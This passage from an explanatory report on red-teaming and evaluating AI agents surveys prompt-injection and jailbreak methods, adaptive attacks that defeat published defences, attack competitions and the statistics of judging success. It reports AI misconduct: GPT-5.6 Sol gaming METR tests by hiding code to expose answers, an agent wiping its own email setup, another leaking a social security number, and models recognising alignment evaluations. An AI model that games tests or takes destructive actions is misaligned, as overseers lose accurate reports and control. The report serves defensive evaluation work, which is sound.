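Longpre and colleagues found that red-teaming research in early 2024 was concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could attack on their own computers without fear of a ban. Open weights don't remove every legal limit. Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if they used the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

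Open-weight models have considerable scientific advantages. A lab that downloads one can keep the same version for years and tell others which file to use. A closed model may change during a study, and the academics who petitioned the Copyright Office complained of undocumented changes to models under test and of developers withdrawing access to internal data they had once provided. With an open-weight model, a lab can also find out why an attack works. When a closed product refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model declined, a filter intercepted the request or the website blocked the answer. A bare open-weight model has no filter or website around it, so any refusal comes from the model.

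Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. This lag matters little to many academics, since a paper that takes eight months to appear will describe an outdated model anyway. It matters more when researchers want to warn of a new danger, because people may already be using the stronger closed model while the researchers wait for an open one to catch up.

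A more serious drawback is that the downloaded model lacks the closed product's filters. A lab can add its own, but it would be guessing at the developer's design. A jailbreak that defeats a bare open-weight model 80% of the time might fail almost every time against a product that checks each answer before showing it. The product might also have a weakness in its memory or tools that the downloaded model doesn't have.

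Open-weight models are therefore good substitutes for studying how attacks work, but not for judging a particular product. A lab can develop an attack on an open model and then try a few dozen prompts on the public product. It would need to check the developer's terms before testing the product, but it would send far fewer forbidden requests.

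## Published attack methods, benchmarks and open competitions

Researchers have published many ways to attack language models, so a lab seldom has to invent its own. Most of these methods follow the same loop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes its four steps: propose an input, score the model's response, select the most promising attempts, and use them to write the next ones. The methods differ mainly in who or what proposes the inputs, which determines the access they need and how much they cost.

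### The main methods

In manual probing, a person carries out every step. Someone testing Fernley's agent might claim a refund for a lamp that arrived safely, learn from the reply that the courier recorded a delivery, and then say that a neighbour must have taken the parcel. The tester needs only an ordinary account and time. Good testers adapt quickly, but skill varies a lot from one tester to another. Testers also miss attacks they don't think of, and few will repeat one request a thousand times to catch a rare failure.

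Gradient search uses white-box access to calculate which small changes to the input would help the attack. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a 20-token ending for a forbidden request. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable because a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites newer evidence that such attacks work less well on larger, more recent models. Gradient search also tends to miss the plausible stories that a fraudster would try first.

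A tester can instead have another language model write the attacks, which requires only black-box access. Nasr and colleagues kept a pool of candidate attacks, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve them, and had a separate model score each result from 1 to 10. They allowed 800 queries per scenario. Successful searches typically took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the target and its defence. The tester can also use reinforcement learning to retrain the attacking model on its own successes, which takes more compute. Kurakin and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to produce attacks that resemble one another.

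Automated search misses anything its score doesn't reward, and the score can reward the wrong thing. One of Nasr and colleagues' attacking models earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, although this wasn't a useful test of the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

An automated search for attacks can also fail without showing that a model is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, describes an automated attack whose score stayed at zero against most of the defended models, so the attacker had no signal to improve on. The paper does not count those runs as evidence of robustness. To interpret a report of zero successful attacks, readers need to know whether the same attack worked on an undefended model.

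Multi-turn testing spreads an attack over a conversation, so that each request looks reasonable in light of the last. A person or a model can do it through an ordinary account, but each attempt takes more effort, and thorough testing is hard. A tester who chooses among five replies at each of ten turns could produce almost ten million different conversations. A successful attack is also hard to repeat, because the model may answer differently at the second turn, so that the rest of the script no longer fits.

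Agents that read outside material also need a different kind of test, for indirect prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent reads while working for a user. The user may never notice. For example, a seller on Fernley's site could write a product description that tells the agent to send customers' addresses to the seller.

To test for this, a team must control something the agent reads and should have a copy of the agent with simulated tools. Building that copy is often most of the work. Published tests usually make the attacker's job easier than it would be in practice, because testers can see the agent's earlier conversation and know which action to aim for. These tests may also miss attacks that unfold over several days or documents.

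### What benchmarks fix, and why they age

Two labs can both report that an attack worked 80% of the time and mean very different things, since one may have asked for rude poems and the other for bomb instructions. A shared benchmark fixes the attacker's goals, the judge that decides what counts as success, and the threat model (what the attacker knows and can do).

Three benchmarks from 2024 did much to establish this practice for chatbots. HarmBench provided a common list of harmful requests and a trained classifier to judge the answers. JailbreakBench added explicit threat models and a public archive of jailbreaks that others could rerun. StrongREJECT focused on the judge. Because a model can agree to help and then give useless advice, the judge scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

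All three mainly concern a user who asks for harmful text. Newer benchmarks test agents that take actions. AgentDojo, the most widely used, has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). InjecAgent also covers agents that call tools, WASP covers web browsing and OS-Harm covers computer use. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared eight agent benchmarks while making the case for their own, which is regularly updated and checks whether an attack stays hidden from the user. They found that none of the eight did either.

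Fixed sets of attacks quickly become outdated. Nasr and colleagues found that AgentDojo's stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. Their adaptive search, which revised its attacks in response to the model's behaviour, succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. Anyone who had run only the stock attack could have concluded that the model was immune.

Public tests may also have appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. The goals in a benchmark stay useful longer than its attacks. Nasr and colleagues reused AgentDojo's scenarios and replaced only the hostile text, an approach that lets a small lab update an old benchmark with few resources.

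Newer benchmarks try to deal with ageing. *OpenART* (2026) keeps changing the simulated environment, and its typical task requires 32 tool calls, each dependent on the one before. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) uses a model to generate new cases, then freezes a selection so that everyone can run the same test, though that selection will presumably age like older benchmarks.

Kurakin and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants something harmless and unrelated to the user's request. In one, a user books a tutoring session and hidden text tries to make the agent record a blood pressure reading. Since the instruction isn't dangerous, a model passes only if it ignores the instruction because the user didn't give it. This makes the scenarios a cleaner test of whether models follow the right person, but they are less useful for predicting harm, since a model that records a blood pressure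 reading for an attacker might still refuse to send him money.

### Defences against an attacker who knows them

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack suited to each defence and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They report success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

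The table gives some of their results on AgentDojo. The stock attack failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, so for that model the table gives only the results from the search.

| Defence | How it works | Stock attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
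| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | A separate model looks for injections | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a dummy task and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The defence MELON also runs the agent with summarising the outside text as its only task. If the agent takes the same action as in the real task, MELON flags the text as containing an instruction. An attacker who knows this can adapt by wording the instruction so that it applies only during the real task. Against another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 95% of the time with this knowledge and 76% without it.

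The headline figure fits Gemini much better than GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting-based defences give no more protection than an undefended model, yet Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. They report large differences between runs, so that drop could be partly luck, and they expect attacks with a bigger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too. Someone should repeat the comparison with and without Spotlighting before dismissing it.

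Some protection also came from making the agent less useful. With PIGuard on, Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. A retailer using the agent would get complaints about failed tasks even if no one tried to defraud it.

The study also compared the search with more than 500 people who took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them scored 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search.

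Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads anything untrusted, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore doesn't show that every defence fails. A university lab might also struggle to repeat all the work. The lead researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and they used a closed model without safety training for reinforcement learning.

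Later work supports the main finding, but the size of the effect varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences for a small open-weight model. Averaged across the defences, the strongest fixed attack on each succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) extends the approach to web agents, letting the attacker redesign a deceptive pop-up over up to ten rounds.

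*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine ways to protect secrets held by a model, using more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only checking the model's output with ordinary application code held, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can find a known secret in text fairly easily, but recognising a dishonest refund is harder. Even so, Fernley should put its €200 limit in the code that issues refunds, because persuading the model can't change the limit there.

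### Open competitions

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition to break AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and medical records, and over 62,000 attacks succeeded. Automated judges assessed the attempts first, and competitors could appeal to human experts.

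Attackers got every model to break its rules at least once in every setting. Attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7% of user sessions, while attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%. More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack.

Many of the attacks worked on more than one model. The organisers selected 4,700 of them for a benchmark called ART and ran it on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Most models broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts per setting. The organisers planned to keep ART's leaderboard private and update it through further competitions, to stop developers from tuning their models to the known attacks.

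Dziemian and colleagues describe the follow-up, which offered $40,000 and covered only indirect prompt injection. This time, attackers usually also had to keep the user from noticing. In one setting, they had to make the agent mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

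The fall from 27.1% isn't evidence of progress, because the models, settings and rules had changed and the new rates counted individual attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that the rates don't measure security in real use. Participants could choose how much effort to spend on each model, and they knew more about the agent than a real attacker usually would.

For a lab with a small budget, the most useful result may be how well attacks transferred between models. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, worked on Opus. A lab that develops its attacks on an easy open model may therefore learn very little if they fail on a strong closed product.

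Competitions are cheap for the number of attacks they collect. Prize money came to less than $3 per successful attack in the first competition and less than $5 in the second, excluding staff, software and the cost of running the models. But the participants were less varied than their number suggests. In the second competition, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several settings and models, and four of these groups each came entirely from a different person. Commissioners should look at who produced the successful attacks as well as how many people signed up.

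Gray Swan has continued the contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also announces a three-week bug bounty on agents in commercial use, which it calls the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind. That description needs independent support because Beam's developer is a co-sponsor. Still, testing real products would remove one of the main weaknesses of the earlier contests.

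By autumn 2026, the contest's attacks were becoming less effective. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that fewer than 1% of these attacks succeeded when reused against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 AI agents worked in pairs, shared notes and copied one another's best ideas. Together, the agents could make up to 320 attempts per scenario.

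When Gemini 4 Argon powered these agents, no target was fully robust. Argon was the most robust target, resisting attacks in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts but only 66% after the full number of attempts. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, resisted in 1%. Weaker Gemini models broke Argon in at most about 1% of scenarios within 150 attempts, so a tester using last year's model as the attacker would have found Argon almost fully robust.

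The study tested the Gemini models without the filters used in Google's products, and it tested no closed model from a rival, so it can't show how Google's products compare with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. It does give commissioners good reason to ask which model wrote the attacks and how many attempts it had.

### Six agents in a shared laboratory

Competitions specify in advance what counts as a failure. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, mostly from universities, instead looked for failures that nobody had specified. They ran six agents using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer, an email account and access to a shared chat, and could rewrite its own instructions. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents,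 some helpfully and some with hostile intent.

One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret from its owner. Ash agreed but inadvertently revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it further and approved a drastic alternative, it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner's agent could no longer access its mail, but the message remained on the email provider's server.

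Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger a social security number that appeared in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the number. Jarvis would have passed a benchmark that tested only the direct request.

Shapira and colleagues report 11 such cases and at least ten significant security breaches. They also describe five attempts that didn't go as planned. One agent rejected more than 14 variations on a set of injection attacks, and another refused to forge an email. Several researchers failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded, which shows that a few failed attacks are weak evidence that an agent is secure.

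Shapira and colleagues say their study was not meant to estimate how often agents fail. They didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. The software was new and unreliable, and the agents had far more freedom than a sensible company would allow. The two kinds of model also had different owners and visitors, so the cases can't show which was safer. But one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, and readers can check the examples against the online chat logs.

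Others have since examined the same type of agent more systematically. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) describes 205 test cases in 13 categories, run on six agents. *AutoRedClaw* covers seven agents, including OpenClaw and two leading coding agents, with four models. Both evaluations are better for comparing products. However, the first paper's 13 categories come from conventional computer attacks, such as stealing passwords and moving through a network, and none obviously covers an agent that destroys its own mailbox to protect a stranger's secret.

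### Which design to use

A team comparing two products, or one product before and after an update, can still let the attacker adapt to each, as Nasr and colleagues did, as long as the goals and budget stay the same. A competition is better for finding out what inventive outsiders will try, but its success rates depend on who enters. Open-ended exploration is best when the team doesn't yet know what to look for, but it gives the weakest evidence of how common a problem is.

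Fernley could use all three at different times. Before the launch, its complaints staff could spend a few days misusing a copy of the agent filled with invented orders. They might discover that it cancels an honest customer's order to settle an argument, a failure nobody had thought to list. The research company could then add a repeatable version of that test to the attacks it reruns after updates. A public contest can wait until Fernley has enough staff to judge the entries.

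### What publication does to a test

Publication lets others find mistakes, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke defences that had published test results and, in many cases, code that outsiders could run. They argue that withholding their own methods would be more dangerous than releasing them, because companies would go on installing defences that only appear to work. This is convincing for general methods, which attackers can often work out for themselves, but less so for a ready-made attack on a product that people are using today.

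Researchers often withhold their strongest attacks for that reason, which makes their results harder to replicate. Kurakin and colleagues found only one reproducible, open-source adaptive attacker to compare with theirs. It broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while a version of theirs broke 6. These successes are too few to rank the two methods reliably, and without other reproducible attackers to run, nobody can say how either compares with the rest of the field.

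As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues released their testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. Developers received the attacks on their own models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Outsiders can ask for a test against the full benchmark, but academics who want to study the best attacks have much less to work with than the sponsors do.

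Because academics need new results to publish, familiar attacks also get less attention than they deserve. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among those their search used, and two of the three most successful strategies in Dziemian and colleagues' contest were forms of social engineering that researchers had described years earlier. A deployer most needs to know whether these familiar attacks still work on its own product, in all the languages its customers use, and whoever commissions that testing should expect to pay for it.

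Once a test is public, developers can train against it. This stops people who merely copy published attacks, but it can improve the score much more than the defence. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% against AgentDojo's stock attack. Nasr and colleagues' search for attacks raised that rate to 96%. Testers can keep some attacks private and compare their results with those of the published ones, much as Epoch AI held back the solutions to 50 FrontierMath problems.

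## Measuring the results and checking that they are valid

Testers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test goals, for which a judge decides that the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. Changing the judge or the way of counting can make the rate several times higher, even if the system under test stays the same.

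### What the success rate counts

Suppose Fernley's research company writes 100 goals, such as getting a refund for a lamp that arrived safely, and tries each one 50 times. It could report any of these rates:

| Rate | Calculation | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts ÷ all 5,000 attempts | The chance that a single try works |
| Per goal, one try | Goals reached on the first try ÷ 100 | How much an attacker gets by asking once |
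| Per goal, best of *k* tries | Goals reached at least once in *k* tries ÷ 100 | How much a persistent attacker gets |
| One attack for every goal | Goals reached with one fixed wording ÷ 100 | How useful a shared jailbreak would be |

If each try has a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The company could therefore report either 2% or 64% for the same 5,000 conversations.

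This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that all the goals are equally hard. If attacks reached two of the 100 goals on every try and never reached the other 98, the success rate per try would still be 2%, but 50 tries would also reach only 2% of the goals. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 settings, some of which made the output more random. The success rate per try stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that worked at least once in 49 tries rose. The added randomness gave many requests that would otherwise have failed every time a slight chance of working on each try, and therefore a larger chance of working at least once in 49.

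Fernley should set *k* to the number of tries a fraudster could realistically make. If it froze a claim after three failed attempts, a 2% chance of success per try would become about 6% over three tries, although a fraudster with several accounts could make more attempts.

If the company tries 20 wordings on the same 100 goals and reports the success rate of the best one, that wording will have come first partly by luck. The company should test it again on new goals.

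### When two rates can't be compared

One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported an 89% success rate for its own method against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the gradient search. But the new method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings and kept the most promising of the 392, while the gradient search had only one response per goal. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap doesn't show that the new method is better.

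Comparing two attack success rates is meaningful only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. Two papers may differ in their goals, the number of tries, what the attacker knows or what counts as success. A larger sample doesn't fix these differences, because it only makes the estimates of two different quantities more precise.

Chouldechova and colleagues also sent the same undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each. With the model's sampling set to be very random, 83% of the requests worked at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with a different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60%. Llama 2 is an old model, and newer ones may resist repetition better. Even so, researchers who report a best-of-50 rate for an attack should also report the rate for 50 plain requests.

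### Judges and their mistakes

Suppose an attack works on 5% of attempts, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 10% of failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts, the judge flags 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures. The measured success rate is therefore 14%, and about two-thirds of the flagged attempts actually failed.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

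true rate = (reported rate − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − wrong-flag rate)

(0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects a measured rate for classification errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, estimating their error rates from a calibration set that people usually have to label. The correction works only if the judge makes mistakes as often in the test as it did on that set.

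The correction can also leave a lot of uncertainty. If people checked 200 failed attacks and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 20, the real wrong-flag rate could plausibly be from 7% to 15%. The corrected success rate in the example could then be from zero to about 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge does little better than chance, because the denominator approaches zero.

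Judges both miss successful jailbreaks and flag failed ones. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 model outputs. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the successful jailbreaks, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three general chat models made fewer wrong flags or about as many, but caught only 6% to 65% of the successful jailbreaks.

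Small models can be especially poor judges. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters understated jailbreak success more than twentyfold, and that one reported a success rate of 0.0% where people and larger judges found many successes. Such a judge can still agree with a much stronger one on nearly four-fifths of all replies, because most replies are refusals. Overall agreement is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a 0% rate from an AI judge puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people have checked some of the records.

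Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight common judges on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models, and the reported attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator found little difference between the models, but one judge made the older model look more vulnerable and another the newer one. The second judge had flagged many refusals as harmful, mostly refusals of requests about bombs or weapons.

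All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator had marked as successes, so they disagreed most often on the replies that mattered most. The only annotator was one of the researchers, and another person might have classified some replies differently.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also looked at hard cases and found that four judges did only slightly better than chance. That result is easy to overstate because people had labelled only replies that a different judge had already flagged, which left out the obvious refusals. The paper's counts of harmful replies in the labelled set also don't match its percentages.

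Its warning about repeated sampling is still sound. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies as compliant. If the tester samples 392 replies per goal and the judge's mistakes are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on about 98% of the goals. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal, and someone should read them.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, is unusually open about its judge's errors. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that the judge misses 16.4% of hazardous replies and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. At those rates, a system that never gave a hazardous reply would appear to fail more than a third of the time. MLCommons therefore grades systems against a fixed reference and warns readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise.

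Relative grading helps only if the judge treats the systems alike. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge correctly grades 80% of each system's replies. The measured failure rates still average 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge flags one system's replies more readily. Testers should therefore report the judge's false positive and false negative rates separately for each system.

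Fernley can avoid much of this trouble. If the research company uses invented orders and knows which ones qualify for a refund, ordinary code can check whether the agent refunded any of the others. A person or an AI judge will still have to check for vaguer failures, such as a misleading promise.

### Reward hacking and the choice of score

Even an accurate judge can credit a model with an ability it didn't use. METR measures tasks by how long they take a person, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting them.

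GPT-5.6 Sol raised a harder problem. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
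|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks it most needed, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

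METR considered none of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a reasonable fallback, but relying on OpenAI's scores made the conclusion less independent of the developer. Publishing all three figures was much better than choosing one, because readers could see that the scoring rule affected the result more than anything else did.

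### Budget

More than one study has found that larger token budgets raise scores. The UK AI Security Institute found gains of up to 59% when it increased the budget tenfold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them from the Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including those for hacking and advanced mathematics.

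Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the progress from one model to the next, even if everyone uses the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of score against budget and comparing models over the same range of budgets.

Their results also depend on whether the model gets feedback. In the hacking tests, the harness showed the model whether it had succeeded. That seems fair for an attack, since a real attacker can tell when a break-in works. The same feedback would exaggerate performance on a task where the user can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. For the other five benchmarks, the researchers ran versions with and without feedback, so readers can choose the one that fits their own case.

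### Evaluation awareness

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by leading it to believe that high scores might cause the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But in 52% of the test samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised it was in an alignment evaluation, against 0% of the comparison samples.

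The good result is evidence of how the model behaved in the test, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought nobody was checking, because recognising the test may have influenced its answers. Without the reasoning records, Apollo could have reported the good result but not that the model had recognised the test.

A lower awareness figure would not necessarily be better. Forkast quotes Apollo Research as saying of GPT-5.6 Sol that less visible awareness could mean either that the model is less aware or that evaluators can see less of its awareness. Forkast concludes that the model has learned to hide its awareness, which goes further than Apollo's statement. Apollo reports on its *Scheming research* page that it found no evidence that Sol poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with.

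### Refusals

SecureBio tested two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the later version scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%.

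Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers eight of the other 10 correctly. Its score is 8% if refusals count as wrong and 80% if the tester leaves them out. Neither figure shows what it would score if it didn't refuse, since the questions it answered may have been easier than the rest. A report should give both scores and the refusal rate.

A model can also refuse a request and still help with it. In one task, SecureBio asked the model to design DNA fragments that would evade a supplier's safety screening. The model refused wholly or partly in 23% of runs, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer in those runs. A judge that looked only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have counted them as safe.

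### Contamination and broken tasks

Contamination occurs when a model has already seen the test or can find the answers during it. Outside testers have difficulty measuring it because developers rarely disclose all their training data. If a model gets 80% on public tasks and 55% on newly written ones, contamination is a likely explanation, but the tester should first check that the new tasks aren't harder.

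Broken tasks can push a score in either direction. A missing file can make a capable model fail, and an answer left in an old version of the code can let a weak one pass. In tests of safeguards, the requests may be harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of supposedly forbidden requests that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests in the set's political category, they found one that a model would clearly break OpenAI's policy by answering, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly allowed. The study that used the set had reported success rates above 80% in that category and treated them as evidence of unsafe models.

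These problems are easy to spot once someone reads the tasks. A tester should read at least a sample of tasks and answers, including the successes, because people tend to look for faults in a test only when the result disappoints them.

### Why a clean result is usually weaker evidence

If an attack fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 300 independent tries would all fail about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 1% is roughly the upper limit at 95% confidence. For any large number of tries *n* without a success, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*.

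A fraudster who made another 300 tries at a 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of getting at least one refund.

The limit assumes that the tries are independent, that they resemble real attacks and that the judge would have noticed any success. If the judge catches only 60% of successes, the limit rises to about 1.7%. If the 300 tries were small rewordings of one trick, Fernley may learn little more from them than from a few tries, and nothing about a different trick.

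One repeatable successful attack is enough to disprove the claim that the agent never pays a refund it doesn't owe, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. A reported success still needs checking, because the judge may be wrong or the test version may differ from the product. This is usually much easier than checking the claim that the agent never fails, since someone can run the attack again and see whether the money goes out.

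A test that finds no failures is still useful, especially for assessing common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how well a test of 520 prompts can distinguish a given failure rate from one half as high. At a rate of 1%, about five failures would be normal, and a result with no failures is about 14 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%. For rarer failures, the test is much less informative. A result with no failures is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, while a single failure is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, argues that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones. The calculation again assumes that tries are nearly independent.

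An attack that better distinguishes weak agents from strong ones can be more informative than a larger sample. Suppose an attack succeeds against 90% of weak agents and 10% of strong ones. If it fails against Fernley's agent, the odds that the agent is strong rise ninefold. If the attack still beat 90% of weak agents but also beat 85% of strong ones, the same failure would raise those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur uses these rates as illustrations, and testers seldom know the real ones. They can at least check that the attack works on an undefended copy of the agent.

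### A checklist for reading a report

OpenAI recommends that evaluation standards require details of the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. Its list has no separate entries for the judge's error rates or statistical uncertainty, so the checklist below adds both. The right-hand column shows what a good report to Fernley might contain.

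| Item | What the report should state | Example for Fernley |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test concerns a capability, a safeguard or a comparison, and which attacker it has in mind | A customer with one account and a free evening can't profitably get refunds he isn't owed |
| System version | The model, its settings, tools and safeguards, and any difference from the product on sale | The launch version with all filters on, connected to a copy of the order system |
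| Harness | The software around the model, and who or what wrote the attacks | Two named testers, plus an AI attacker that revises its messages after each reply |
| Budget | Tries per goal, tokens, time and cost, and whether successes were still rising at the end | 100 goals with 50 tries each; no new goals reached after the 30th try |
| Judge | The definition of success, the judge's version and cutoff, and its error rates for each system | Code checks every payment against the invented orders; a person reads all the conversations that led to one |
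| Uncertainty | Raw counts, a confidence interval and how far the tries depend on one another | Three goals of 100 reached; 95% interval of about 1% to 8%, treating the goals as independent |
| Checks | How many records people read, what they looked for, and how any problems changed the score | Staff read 200 failed attempts and removed two goals because the refund was in fact due |

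## Keeping the test contained

Testing a dangerous ability can itself do damage. To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off the filters that would block its attacks, give it tools and a target, and sometimes connect it to the internet, because a real attacker would be connected. They may repeat the test thousands of times. As Anthropic points out in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these tests also favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles. An agent that gets credit for getting around obstacles may also get around the limits of the test.

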